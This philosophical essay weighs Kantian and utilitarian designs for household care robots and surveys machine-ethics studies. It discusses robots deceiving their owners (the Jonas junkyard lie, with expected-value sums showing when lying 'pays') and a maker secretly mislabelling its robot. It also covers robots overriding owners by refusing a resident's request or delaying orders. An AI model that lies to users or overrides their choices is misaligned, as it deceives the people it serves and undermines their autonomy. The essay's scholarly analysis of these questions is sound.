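Tonkens argues that a Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, and therefore able to act immorally. He also says that people who work on machine ethics want a robot that always acts ethically because its rules determine everything it does. Such a robot is not free, so it isn't a Kantian agent. If engineers made a free one instead, Tonkens thinks they would be treating it merely as a means. To treat it as an end, people would have to respect its dignity and give it rights like their own, which he thinks they should refuse to do until someone gives them a good reason.

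White accepts the challenge and argues that people must grant such rights to suitable kinds of machine. He even holds that the categorical imperative requires engineers to create fully autonomous ones. If he is right, the result would hardly be a household product, because a Jonas with rights could decline to work for Mr Smith and 1X could not sell it for $20,000.

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, John Hooker and Kim (2019) address the fear that an autonomous robot would turn against people. They argue that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, so an agent is ethical to the extent that it governs itself by reasons. But their argument does not show that owning such a robot would be acceptable.

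Others would avoid the problem by building robots that are not moral agents. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue that robots could not meet Kant's standards for moral agency. They add that people may deliberately keep robots from becoming moral persons, provided that the intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature. They see a practical reason to do this, because if robots became persons, it would be immoral to exploit them for the dull, dirty and dangerous work that nobody else wants.

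Sanwoolu similarly proposes that AI systems follow Kantian rules without being Kantian agents. A child whose parents forbid lying can tell the truth consistently before she understands why it matters. For a household robot, this seems the best answer to Tonkens. Tonkens's argument is about creating a being with free will, but a Kantian robot only needs to follow duties derived from Kant's tests. If Jonas is a thing, using it merely as a means doesn't wrong anyone.

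### Conforming to duty without acting from it

The drawback of that answer is that Jonas can only conform to duty. Kant thought an act had moral worth only if the agent did it from duty, out of respect for the moral law. *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?* (Chakraborty and Bhuyan, 2023) argues that acting from duty requires choosing the law over one's competing inclinations. A robot with no inclinations has nothing to overcome. The paper quotes Tonkens's remark that part of the achievement of acting dutifully is that one could have done otherwise.

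Powers regards the missing contest as harmless or even useful. In a later essay that Chakraborty and Bhuyan quote, he describes a Kantian machine that would never suffer from weakness of will and would not need regret or acts of conscience. He accepts that it would not have free will, but suggests that moral reasoning may not depend on free will. Chakraborty and Bhuyan reply that Kant makes moral reasoning and free will inseparable.

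Kant held that the idea of duty doesn't apply to God or the angels, because their wills agree with the moral law automatically. One might say the same of a robot, but Benossi and Bernecker doubt the comparison, partly because robots can have something like inclinations. A self-driving car, for example, may have a rule to protect life and a lower-level rule to keep its passengers comfortable, and these can conflict.

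Chakraborty and Bhuyan are probably right about what Kant meant by a moral agent. But if Jonas deceived Mr Smith, he would complain about what the robot did to him. Kant admitted that people can never be sure they themselves have acted from duty, and patients still rely on nurses whose motives they cannot inspect.

Talbot and colleagues, whom Sanwoolu discusses, argue that deontological standards should not apply to AI systems at all, because these systems are not moral agents. Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems cannot have duties or deserve blame, but replies that designers can still constrain them with deontological principles. The duties then belong to the designers. Chakraborty and Bhuyan likewise hold the people who design and program the machine morally responsible.

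### Conflicting duties and unfinished ones

If Mr Smith's daughter had earlier got Jonas to promise to report any missed pills, Jonas would have to break its promise to one of them. Kant denied that real duties ever conflict. He thought that only the grounds for duties do, and that the stronger ground determines the duty, but he gave no general method for telling which is stronger. Della Foresta raises moral conflict as a problem for deontological machines. A manufacturer could prevent this case by having Jonas refuse any promise that might conflict with an earlier one. The manufacturer could also use Ross's prima facie duties, though Jonas's owner would then be less sure that it would keep its word.

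Imperfect duties cause a different difficulty because they leave latitude in how to meet them. That latitude lets a Kantian robot stay and cook Harriet's dinner instead of leaving for Somalia, but it also makes it hard to say whether a robot should leave its owner's tasks to help a stranger, a question Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) raise in *Why Machine Ethics?*. A robot that helped one stranger a year would arguably meet the duty, but most people would expect it to stop for a man having a heart attack outside the house. The duty to help a reluctant patient also doesn't specify whether the robot should prompt him three times a day or ten.

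Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose Kantian principles for machines and add a utilitarian one, on which an action must produce at least as much utility as any alternative. This would determine how many reminders a robot should give a patient. But McDonald objects that the person giving the orders may not want the most beneficial action. If he tells his car to take him to buy brie, hearing that he could be doing more for society doesn't help him. A weaker version would let the robot use utility only to choose among the ways of doing its job that its duties permit. It could then choose the number of reminders that does a patient the most good, but it would not be free to trick him.

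McDonald also notes that their version of the universal law test leaves out Kant's later stage, which yields the duty to help. A robot using this version could therefore ignore a stranger's needs altogether.

### Whether the robot may ever lie

In his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, Kant argued that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in the house. He was discussing someone who cannot avoid answering yes or no. If Harriet's violent former husband called to ask whether she was at home, Robbie could decline to answer. But if Robbie declined only when she was in, he could infer that she was there. A rule never to tell callers who is at home would protect her without a lie.

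Korsgaard argues in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that the universal law test permits lying to the murderer. The murderer is hiding his purpose and assumes nobody has guessed it, so he would believe the answer even if everyone lied to murderers. She thinks the humanity formula still forbids the lie, but treats that formula as an ideal that people may depart from when dealing with evil. That exception would not cover Mr Smith, who just doesn't want to exercise.

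Kant also considered a case closer to a robot's daily work. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, a master orders his servant to tell a visitor that he is not at home. The lie lets the master slip away from a guard sent to arrest him and commit a serious crime that the guard would have prevented. Kant holds the servant partly to blame. A manufacturer who agreed with Kant would not let owners order their robots to say they were out, although many owners might want to.

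He was less certain about politeness. In the same book, he asks whether signing a letter "your obedient servant" is a lie, and observes that it deceives nobody. He leaves open what to say to an author who asks whether you like his work. If Harriet shows Robbie a bad painting, Robbie could truthfully praise the colours, but a hint of evasion might hurt her as much as a blunt answer. As Sanwoolu notes, following the philosopher Dunn, a maxim against lying does not specify which statements are lies, so this too takes judgement.

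A robot that says it missed its owner expresses a feeling it does not have. Robert Sparrow argues in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that people must delude themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it. John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), denies that a robot's show of emotion is best understood as deception. He worries more about robots that conceal abilities they do have, such as one that turns its head away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

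For a Kantian, much depends on what the owner believes. If Harriet takes "I missed you" as a greeting, it deceives her no more than the polite closing of a letter would. If a lonely man keeps paying a subscription because he thinks the robot would be sad without him, the company is using him merely as a means. The company would also be the one lying, since the robot has no feelings to misreport.

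Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell defend robot lies more directly. In *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), they argue that social robots need to be able to deceive, and that the ethics of a deception depends on its motive. On that view, Jonas's threat about the junkyard might be acceptable because it is meant to benefit Mr Smith's health. A Kantian would reply that Mr Smith still has no say in the matter, even if the motive is good.

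That reply is least convincing when the truth does no good. A man with dementia might ask his robot every morning where his wife is, though she died three years ago. If the robot tells him, he grieves as if for the first time and has forgotten by lunch, whereas if it says she is at the shops, he eats his breakfast. The universal law test may not forbid this lie, because even if every carer told it, he would forget and believe it again the next day. The humanity formula does seem to forbid it, since he cannot agree to a deception he doesn't know about. The robot could ask him about her or bring out photographs, which is honest and may be enough. But if he insists on an answer, a robot that never lies must either hurt him or refuse to talk about his wife, and it is hard to see how that respects him more than the lie would.

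However, he might have asked his family, while he was well, to let the robot say she was at the shops. McDonald's locked car shows that agreeing in advance does not justify everything. But the car would use the driver's future self for other people's benefit, while this lie would serve the man himself in a way he had chosen. A Kantian manufacturer could perhaps allow it. Jonas has no such permission, and Mr Smith can still give or refuse it.

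## Whether people's rejection of a design counts against it morally

Mr Smith can reject Jonas altogether, not just the lie, by sending the robot back to the shop. Thousands of other owners might do the same, even if philosophers had shown that Jonas had the right design. Their refusal might be a sign that the philosophers had missed something, or it might be plain dislike. Even if it were only dislike, the robots would help nobody if their owners didn't use them.

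### Approval, refusal and moral fault

People can approve of a design that is wrong. Suppose a care home held a vote on whether its night robot should sedate a woman who shouts. Her five neighbours could outvote her, but that would not give them a right to sedate her. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, make the same point about driverless cars. In studies of whom to save when not everyone can live, many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminate by race, class or disability. According to the paper, policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is.

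A survey may also leave out the people who bear the risk. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi warns that policymakers who look only at social acceptance can overlook ethical aspects of a technology, particularly when its risks cross borders or fall on later generations, and argues that they need to analyse ethical acceptability as well. A household robot poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because Harriet's visitors and neighbours have to live with a robot that only she chose.

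People's refusal of a design doesn't make it wrong either, but it may be a sign that something is wrong with it. Savulescu and colleagues reject the idea that designers should ignore the public and simply apply moral theory. Philosophers have no agreed theory to apply, and their theories rest partly on their own intuitions, which can shift with the wording of a question just as other people's do. Relying on philosophers' intuitions alone would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few". Savulescu and colleagues assume, as many philosophers do, that an intuition gives some support to a moral view unless it turns out to come from prejudice or bias, and that it gives more support if people in different cultures share it. Roeser similarly argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that people's emotions about a risk can draw attention to moral aspects that would otherwise go unnoticed.

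It therefore matters why people reject a robot, which a count of returns doesn't show. Someone who rejects Stretch because it looks like a coat hanger has no moral complaint. An owner who returns his robot because it told his daughter about his pills has a moral complaint, and a designer who scored that disclosure as a small gain should check what she left out of the calculation. A man who returns his robot because it is as polite to his foreign nurse as it is to him has revealed a fault in himself.

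### Counting refusals in the sum

A utilitarian has to count every return, including the one from the man who dislikes foreigners, because a robot does good only where people keep it. As an invented example, suppose design A does 10 units of good in each household that keeps it, and design B does 6. If 20% of households keep A and 60% keep B, the average good per household offered a robot is

A: 0.20 × 10 = 2.0

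B: 0.60 × 6 = 3.6

The manufacturer should build B, although A does more good in every home that has it. A would be the better choice only if more than 36% of households kept it. More generally, the number of households that keep A must be more than 60% of the number that keep B.

Economists have studied a real choice with this structure. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) starts from the finding that most people want driverless cars to minimise total harm in a crash but would adopt only a car that put its passengers first. Driverless cars have fewer accidents than ordinary cars, so a regulator who requires them to minimise harm in a crash may keep people in more dangerous cars. The paper uses game theory to find the best level of passenger protection, given that people can refuse to adopt the cars. Making the cars safer can raise or lower that level, presumably because each extra adopter then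 prevents more accidents, but people also need less persuading to adopt.

The manufacturer could also offer a free trial of A. If that raised the share of households keeping A to 40%, A would yield 4.0, more than B. Or she could sell both designs. If the 20% who would keep A chose it and the other 40% took B, the yield would be 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 6 = 4.4, more than either design achieves alone.

Savulescu and colleagues oppose that kind of free choice for cars, because buyers would choose cars that protected them and their families even when that endangered everyone else. They think it is acceptable for governments to offer incentives for a more ethical car, or even to coerce people into using one. That argument depends on the danger to others, so it has little force when the choice is between a robot that nags its owner about exercise and one that doesn't.

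The adoption sum can also favour a robot that treats outsiders badly. Suppose design C takes small things from the neighbours for its owner. Each household that keeps it gains 9 units and the neighbours lose 4, for a net good of 5. If 80% of households keep C, it yields 4.0, more than B. A utilitarian could press for a law against C, and that might do more good still. Without such a law, she seems to have a reason to build C.

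### When the best theory recommends another

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a reason to doubt that building B counts against utilitarianism, even though the manufacturer has used the theory to choose a robot that does less good in the home. Parfit considers a more extreme case, in which things might go worse by a theory's own standard if everyone believed it than if they believed something else. The theory would then imply that everyone should come to believe something else. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing but denies that this shows it to be false, because whether a theory is true doesn't depend on whether believing it does good.

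He imagines that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes belief in it have bad effects. This would be depressing, but it would not be evidence against the theory. Similarly, if customers returned A for no good reason, their refusal would count against building A, because the robots would sit unused, but not against how A would have treated people who kept it. If they returned it because it lied to them, however, their refusal might also be evidence against how A treats people.

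The manufacturer can go on believing utilitarianism while her robots follow rules, so she isn't quite in the position Parfit describes. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* objects that consequentialists cannot straightforwardly borrow the decision procedures of people who reject consequentialism. The objection may be less serious for a manufacturer than for a person trying to reform her own thinking, because Jonas can follow a ban on lying without believing anything about why lying is wrong.

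Parfit thinks consequentialism would be at most partly self-effacing. If everyone forgot it and adopted a more ordinary morality, nobody would know to revise that morality when circumstances changed. A few people should therefore keep believing consequentialism and keep evidence of why the others gave it up. The same precaution makes sense for a company. If its engineers forget that they banned lying because owners returned robots that lied, they won't know to reconsider the ban when owners start asking for comforting lies.

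### Whether a maker may hide how its robot decides

With these invented figures, the manufacturer could do more good, and make more money, by selling A and describing it as B. If 60% of households kept it, it would yield 0.60 × 10 = 6.0, more than any honest option above. Suppose that only 10% would keep it if the truth came out, for a yield of 1.0. The deception would then have a higher expected yield than B as long as the chance of discovery was below 48%. Counting the distress of the people deceived would lower that threshold, but would not rule out the deception in principle.

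Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, accepted this kind of reasoning. In a passage collected in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he argues that an act that would be wrong if done openly may be right if done in secret. For example, he thought that if everybody recognised that lies are sometimes legitimate, the general feeling against lying would fade and people would lie far too often. He thought utilitarians should keep even this opinion about secrecy fairly secret. Bernard Williams called this approach "Government House" utilitarianism because it treats most people as colonial administrators treated the natives. In this case, the company's head office would be in the administrators' position and Mr Smith in the natives'.

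Building a robot that doesn't calculate requires no secrecy. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, distinguishes indirect theories from esoteric ones. Under an indirect theory, such as Hare's, everyone may know the basic principle, even if they mostly decide by rules. Under an esoteric theory, some people ought not to believe the principle. A manufacturer could state in the manual that her robots never lie, and that she built them this way because she expects honest robots to do more good in the long run. She would be using utilitarianism indirectly and hiding nothing. Selling A as B is different because it works only if the owners don't know they have A.

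Many philosophers hold that a moral theory must be fit for people to acknowledge openly. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of this requirement. The weakest rules out only theories that, in some circumstances, nobody should believe. A stronger one also rules out theories that some people should not believe. The strongest, which comes from John Rawls, adds that people must be able to acknowledge the theory publicly. Eggleston rejects all three as unreasonably demanding and says they assume what they need to prove. A consequentialist judges even the teaching of a moral theory by its results, so she has no reason to judge secrecy differently.

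*Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, also defends Sidgwick, arguing that the possibility of a secret morality helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even while disapproving of some of its implications. Brad Hooker, whose theory judges acts by rules, replies to them in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He had required that moral rules be suitable for teaching, for guiding behaviour and for justifying one's actions to others.

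Cholbi's objection to secrecy is more useful for robots because it concerns the people who bear the burdens. Moral theories imply that some ways of distributing benefits and burdens are justified. Cholbi argues that whether a burden is justified depends heavily on what the person bearing it could accept from his own point of view, so a theory hidden from him cannot justify it. In the earlier calculation, Jonas scored Mr Smith's worry about the junkyard at 2 units. Mr Smith might remember losing a dog to the pound and score it at 15, but he cannot correct the figure if the company hides how Jonas decides.

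A utilitarian can accept this as a practical warning without agreeing that secrecy is always wrong. Hidden scores are likely to be wrong, and people may discover the secret from the robots' logs. Even if Eggleston is right that a true moral theory could be secret, a company would need unusual confidence to sell a robot on that basis. But if the company could be sure that its scores were right and would stay secret, the utilitarian would have no further objection to deceiving its customers.

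### Consent, publicity and popularity

Under Kant's humanity formula, refusal matters even when it reveals no fault in the design and doesn't reduce the total benefit from adoption. If Mr Smith doesn't want a robot to manage his exercise, his daughter may not install one behind his back, even if it would add years to his life. The decision is his, even if he is foolish to refuse. It can therefore be wrong to use an acceptable design on someone who has refused it.

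Harriet's consent likewise covers only Harriet. If she buys design C, the neighbours who lose their things have not consented, and the robot uses them merely as means to her comfort. They would have the same complaint even if every other household in the country wanted the same design.

Kant also proposed a test of publicity: an act affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Publicity*, 2005). He meant the test for politics, but it applies easily to a company. A manufacturer who announced that she sold A under B's description would sell very few. Jonas's maxim of inventing threats would have the same problem under this test as under the universal law test.

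Kant's publicity test concerns an ideal, rational public, so it doesn't depend on what real customers accept. They could reject a blameless robot or want to buy design C without settling the moral question. Failing the test shows that a maxim is wrong, but passing it doesn't show that the maxim is right.

One difficulty is that some harmless plans also depend on secrecy. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date. A robot that helps Harriet's friends plan a surprise party must also keep the plan from her. The usual solution is to publish a more general policy. The manual could state that the robot keeps harmless surprises secret, and Harriet could turn this off if she hates parties. But a general policy can also hide a lot. Mr Smith could read the public policy "Jonas does whatever is best for your health" and learn almost nothing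 about the junkyard.

Unequal power causes another difficulty. According to the encyclopedia, a ruler strong enough to fear no resistance can openly announce almost anything without defeating his own purpose. Similarly, a company with the only affordable care robot on the market could state prominently that the robot locks doors at night, and people who couldn't manage without one would still buy it. A Kantian should therefore ask that owners have a reasonable alternative as well as a clear manual, because their agreement doesn't count for much if they have no other option.

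### A fair procedure for people who disagree

Utilitarians and Kantians have disagreed for more than two centuries and are unlikely to agree before the next personal robots are designed. *The independence of medical ethics* argues that a coherent moral theory is relatively easy to formulate but may have no realistic chance of becoming a shared framework, which matters because moral questions are ones people share. Rawls responded by looking for political principles that people with different but reasonable moral doctrines could each accept on their own grounds, as *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* explains.

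Savulescu and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for new technologies. Policymakers first collect public attitudes and check that they come from a representative group, don't depend on how the questions are worded and, where possible, match what people do. What people say and what they do can differ widely. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so. A group that includes experts and members of the public then compares the attitudes that pass these checks with several serious moral theories. The more theories support a widespread attitude, the stronger the case for acting on it. If all reasonable theories reject it, the group should reject it too.

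For example, people around the world slightly prefer that a driverless car save women over men. The paper finds no support for this preference in utilitarianism, Kantian ethics or Rawls's contractualism, which holds that fair rules are the ones people would choose without knowing who they would be. The procedure therefore discards the preference. Public attitudes should carry much more weight where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists agree.

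A household version might involve a widower with dementia who asks every morning where his wife is. Suppose most people wanted robots to tell him a comforting lie only if he had given permission while he was well. A utilitarian could support this rule because it spares him grief without making other patients distrust their robots. A Kantian could perhaps accept it because he chose it. A contractualist, reasoning as someone who might turn out to be the patient, would probably want to have that choice. A manufacturer could build robots that follow the rule even though the three would disagree about why it was right.

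Jonas's threat to Mr Smith is a harder case, because a utilitarian may support it and a Kantian will not. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread attitude that some theories support and others reject, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. A later account of the method, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, says it isn't clear when to change the theory and when to change the intuition. A panel can also abuse the screening by calling an attitude it dislikes a bias.

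A manufacturer who is sure of her theory may ask why she should follow a procedure that could choose a worse design. Savulescu and colleagues answer that in a democracy a policy is legitimate only if the public helps make it. This is a good reason for a government to use the procedure when it sets rules for every robot, but a weaker one for a company, because nobody elected it and its customers can buy from someone else. Urquhart, Reedman-Flint and Leesakul (2019), in *Responsible domestic robotics*, favour designing home robots around their users, to close the gap between how makers should build them and how people want to live with them. The two approaches could be combined. A public procedure might forbid any household robot to lock in a competent adult, but let Mr Smith decide whether his robot reminds him to exercise three times a day or ten.

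## Robots programmed to choose by consequences

Even if a company lets Mr Smith choose between three reminders a day and ten, somebody still has to write the program that gives them and decides what to do when he ignores them. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) asked what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging robot should look like. Several programmers have since given a consequentialist answer, that the robot should add up the expected good from each possible action and pick the one with the highest total.

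A robot can add up the expected good and bad consequences of its options each time it acts, or its makers can build the values in beforehand through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) discusses a robot on a bridge that could push one person off to save several others from drowning. If its makers train it with rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, it will push whenever the expected reward for the rescue is larger than the expected penalty for the push. With either method, somebody has to choose the numerical values given to good and bad outcomes.

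### The numbers behind Jonas's lie

The earlier sum for Jonas compared the junkyard lie with saying nothing. Suppose he can also encourage Mr Smith honestly. Getting Mr Smith to exercise is worth 10 units. The lie works with a probability of 0.7 and honest encouragement with a probability of 0.3. If Mr Smith discovers the lie, he loses 12 units, and the chance of that is *q*. The expected values are

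Lie: 0.7 × 10 − 12*q* = 7 − 12*q*

Honest encouragement: 0.3 × 10 = 3

The lie scores higher than honest encouragement only when *q*, the chance of discovery, is below one third. Jonas therefore lies when *q* is 20%, because the lie scores 4.6, but gives honest encouragement when *q* is 40%, because the lie then scores only 2.2.

All these numbers are invented, and a real designer would have to get them from somewhere. She would also have to decide which actions to list. Suppose she adds a plan to try honesty first and lie only if that fails. Its expected value is

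3 + 0.7 × (7 − 12*q*) = 7.9 − 8.4*q*

if the failed attempt doesn't make the lie less convincing. This beats lying straight away, whatever *q* is, and it beats honesty alone as long as *q* is below about 58%. With the longer list, Jonas would start honestly but would then tell a lie that he had rejected as too risky when he had only two options.

The sum also assumes that Mr Smith keeps the benefit of his exercise after he discovers the lie. If he also stops exercising, the lie beats honest encouragement only while *q* is below 21%. According to an article on robot lies from QUT, an Australian university, earlier studies found that people trust robots less after catching them lying. That supports subtracting something for discovery, but it doesn't show whether to subtract 12 units or 50.

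So far, the designer has subtracted nothing for a lie that Mr Smith never discovers. If she subtracted 4 units or more for deceiving him at all, the lie would never score higher than honest encouragement. Interviews reported in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) give her some reason to do so. Everyone consulted, including residents and relatives, put residents' autonomy ahead of care, and one relative said that a robot "should motivate but not decide". But the interviews only rank these values, so the designer would still have to decide how many units to subtract.

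### Utilibot

Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, proposed a design for a household robot based on utilitarianism but reported no working machine. Cloos began with home accidents, which were causing 12 million non-fatal injuries a year in the United States. An earlier home robot, Care-O-bot, had backup sensors and limits on its movement to keep people safe, but Cloos thought a robot able to learn new tasks would have to work out for itself which actions were safe.

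The Utilibot's decision software has four parts. The User Network estimates the owner's health from a medical questionnaire and a wearable sensor, using a web of probabilities that link causes to effects, such as the chance of a stroke in someone with high blood pressure. The Environment Network uses the same method to estimate household dangers and keeps a map of where injuries are likely. The Decision Network adds the robot's possible actions and scores their outcomes from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs. A temperature of 104°F might score −800. A planner then works out the best action for every situation the robot might reach, so the robot can choose a whole course of action rather than just a good next step.

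Utilibot 1.0 would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter. It would mop when its owner was least likely to walk through, and could ask whether she was going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. If it detected a stroke, it would call the emergency services, send them her vital signs, and give her oxygen and an aspirin. Cloos called these actions non-threatening, but aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and the robot would still give it if its tables scored that action too highly.

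The scale also leaves out trust. If Utilibot 1.0 did Jonas's job, Mr Smith's discovery of the lie would not count against it unless it affected his pulse or blood pressure. Otherwise, the lie would score 7 and honesty 3, however likely he was to find out. Cloos planned a second version that would also count pleasure and pain, and a third that would take account of another person. Until the third version, the Utilibot would calculate as a utilitarian might but would not be impartial, since a guest could slip on the wet floor without changing the score.

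Critics had objected that no machine could calculate every consequence for everyone. Cloos replied that the robot could choose actions by expected utility, while utilitarianism remained the standard for judging whether those actions were right. This is a fair reply to the objection about computing power, but it doesn't justify leaving out the guest.

### Robots that simulate before they move

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) put a much simpler calculation into real machines. Their robot uses a simulator they call a consequence engine to model itself, the people nearby and their surroundings. The engine simulates each action the robot could take and scores the danger to everyone involved, including the robot, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

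In their example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the robot goes right, it bumps into her before she reaches the hole. It is programmed to pick the action least dangerous for her, and to consider its own safety only if she is equally safe whatever it does, so it goes right.

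Wächter and Lindner list this design among utilitarian ones, and adding the two columns leads to the same choice here, because going right has the lowest total. But the robot doesn't add them. If the collision would wreck the robot, with a score of 10 for the robot and 4 for the woman, standing still would have the lower total, but the robot would still go right. A utilitarian has no reason to object, since a robot that feels nothing has no well-being to lose.

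Winfield and colleagues tested the design with small wheeled robots called e-pucks and a virtual hole. A second e-puck, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the human. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 actions, each 10 seconds into the future. When alone, the robot steered around the hole every time. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route, made the stand-in swerve away and then continued to its goal, succeeding in every run.

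They then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). It always had time to save one. In the videos, it sometimes set off towards one stand-in, detected the other, turned, and reached neither in time. Its successes depended on chance differences in position and timing that led it to detect one stand-in's danger before the other's.

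The case is easy for utilitarianism, because saving either would be equally good and saving neither would be worst. The robot failed because it kept recalculating without counting the time it lost by turning round. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but didn't because they thought it needed an ethical justification rather than an engineering one. A random choice would have been enough if the robot had stuck to it.

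Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) tested a later version on humanoid NAO robots in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. The robot enforced the best action only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, which prevented needless switching. In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself, went there when ordered to, intercepted a stand-in that was walking towards danger, and delayed obeying an order so that it could intercept the stand-in again. Vanderelst and Winfield didn't repeat the test with two stand-ins, so it isn't clear whether the margin would have prevented the earlier failures.

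Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part to build. Their model assumes that a person walks in a straight line, is safer the further they are from the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot and prefers the robot to obey. These assumptions are enough to predict a collision, but a robot would need a far more detailed model to predict whether Mr Smith would believe a story about a junkyard.

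Winfield argues in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that consequences suit a programmer because a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him that his robot could take account of one kind of moral consideration, which doesn't mean that it chooses the right action overall. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reports that Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine so that they could formally verify how it operates. Verification can show that a robot acts on its scores, but not that the scores are good.

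A robot can also go wrong by stopping its forecast too early. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, describe a simulated rescue vehicle that scores a situation as

100 × people rescued + 50 × people on board − 100 × deaths − exposure to hazards − time spent

In one example, the user sends the vehicle to save John. On the way, it detects Sheila and goes to pick her up, and John's time runs out. The vehicle compared its present situation only with the moment just after picking her up, when she would add 50 points and John would still be alive. A forecast that ran to John's deadline would have subtracted 100 points for his death. The vehicle therefore never weighed Sheila's life against John's, as a utilitarian breaking a commitment for the greater good would have done. A care robot that stopped to answer the doorbell while fetching an inhaler could make the same mistake.

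### Letting users set the values

In all these designs, the designer decides what counts as a good outcome. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, show why a resident might object. Their proposed robot has residents' health as a fixed objective. Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression, asks it for a bag that may contain cigarettes, or only his phone. The robot refuses and suggests chewing gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues acknowledge assuming that Mohammed shares the robot's objective, when he might prefer to smoke.

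Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, let users supply the values. Their robot guides people around public places such as shopping malls and airports, and must choose whom to prioritize when a second person interrupts. Each user ranks several reasons for giving someone priority, from 1 to 5, in an app. The robot also needs information about which of those reasons apply to each user at the time.

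Suppose the robot is taking Alice, who has a small child with her and is in a hurry, to the bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Their rankings include these:

| Give priority to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |

The robot then runs a negotiation inside its own software. It presents one user's claim to the other user's profile, revealing one reason at a time, and calculates

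U = value of the claim revealed so far − value of the receiver's own full claim

using the receiver's ranks for both. If U is above zero, the receiver's profile accepts the claim. Bob's claim goes first because he interrupted. By Alice's ranks, being elderly is worth 2 and her own claim is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so U is −5 and her profile rejects it. The robot then presents her small child to Bob's profile. By his ranks, that is worth 5 and his own claim is worth 4, so U is 1 and his profile accepts. The robot stays with Alice. If neither profile accepts the other's claim, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Laws and certain emergencies override the negotiation.

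Reichert and colleagues tested the program on a simulated robot with ten fictional users. Either user in each of the 45 possible pairs could interrupt the other, which gave 90 cases. The researchers worked out the expected result of each case by hand from the users' profiles, and the program matched all 90. In separate timing tests, decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including about 1 second of preparation. The tests show that the program follows the profiles correctly, but they don't show that its decisions are fair, because the expected results came from the same profiles. The program has not yet been tested with real users.

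Following the owner's values is harder for robots that plan with vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten such models on 8,707 household scenes, each with several plausible actions. In one scene, a robot could mop a slippery hallway or comfort a woman crying there. By default, the models tended to favour safety over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their defaults, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Such a robot might therefore often fail to put privacy first even when its owner told it to.

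### Whether an owner-set robot is still utilitarian

Reichert and colleagues say that utilitarianism inspired their utility function, but the function is only loosely utilitarian. The ranks reflect what users think should give someone priority, not how much anyone stands to gain or lose. For example, Alice's own ranks give her claim 7 points whether her child can wait two minutes or twenty.

The robot compares the two claims within each user's profile, without adding the users' scores together. Suppose it is guiding Ann, who has a disability, when Ben interrupts because the crowd is making him anxious. Ann scores disability 3 and crowd anxiety 2, while Ben scores them 1 and 5. Adding the scores would give Ben's claim 7 points and Ann's 4. But each user scores their own claim higher than the other's, so the robot follows first come, first served and stays with Ann.

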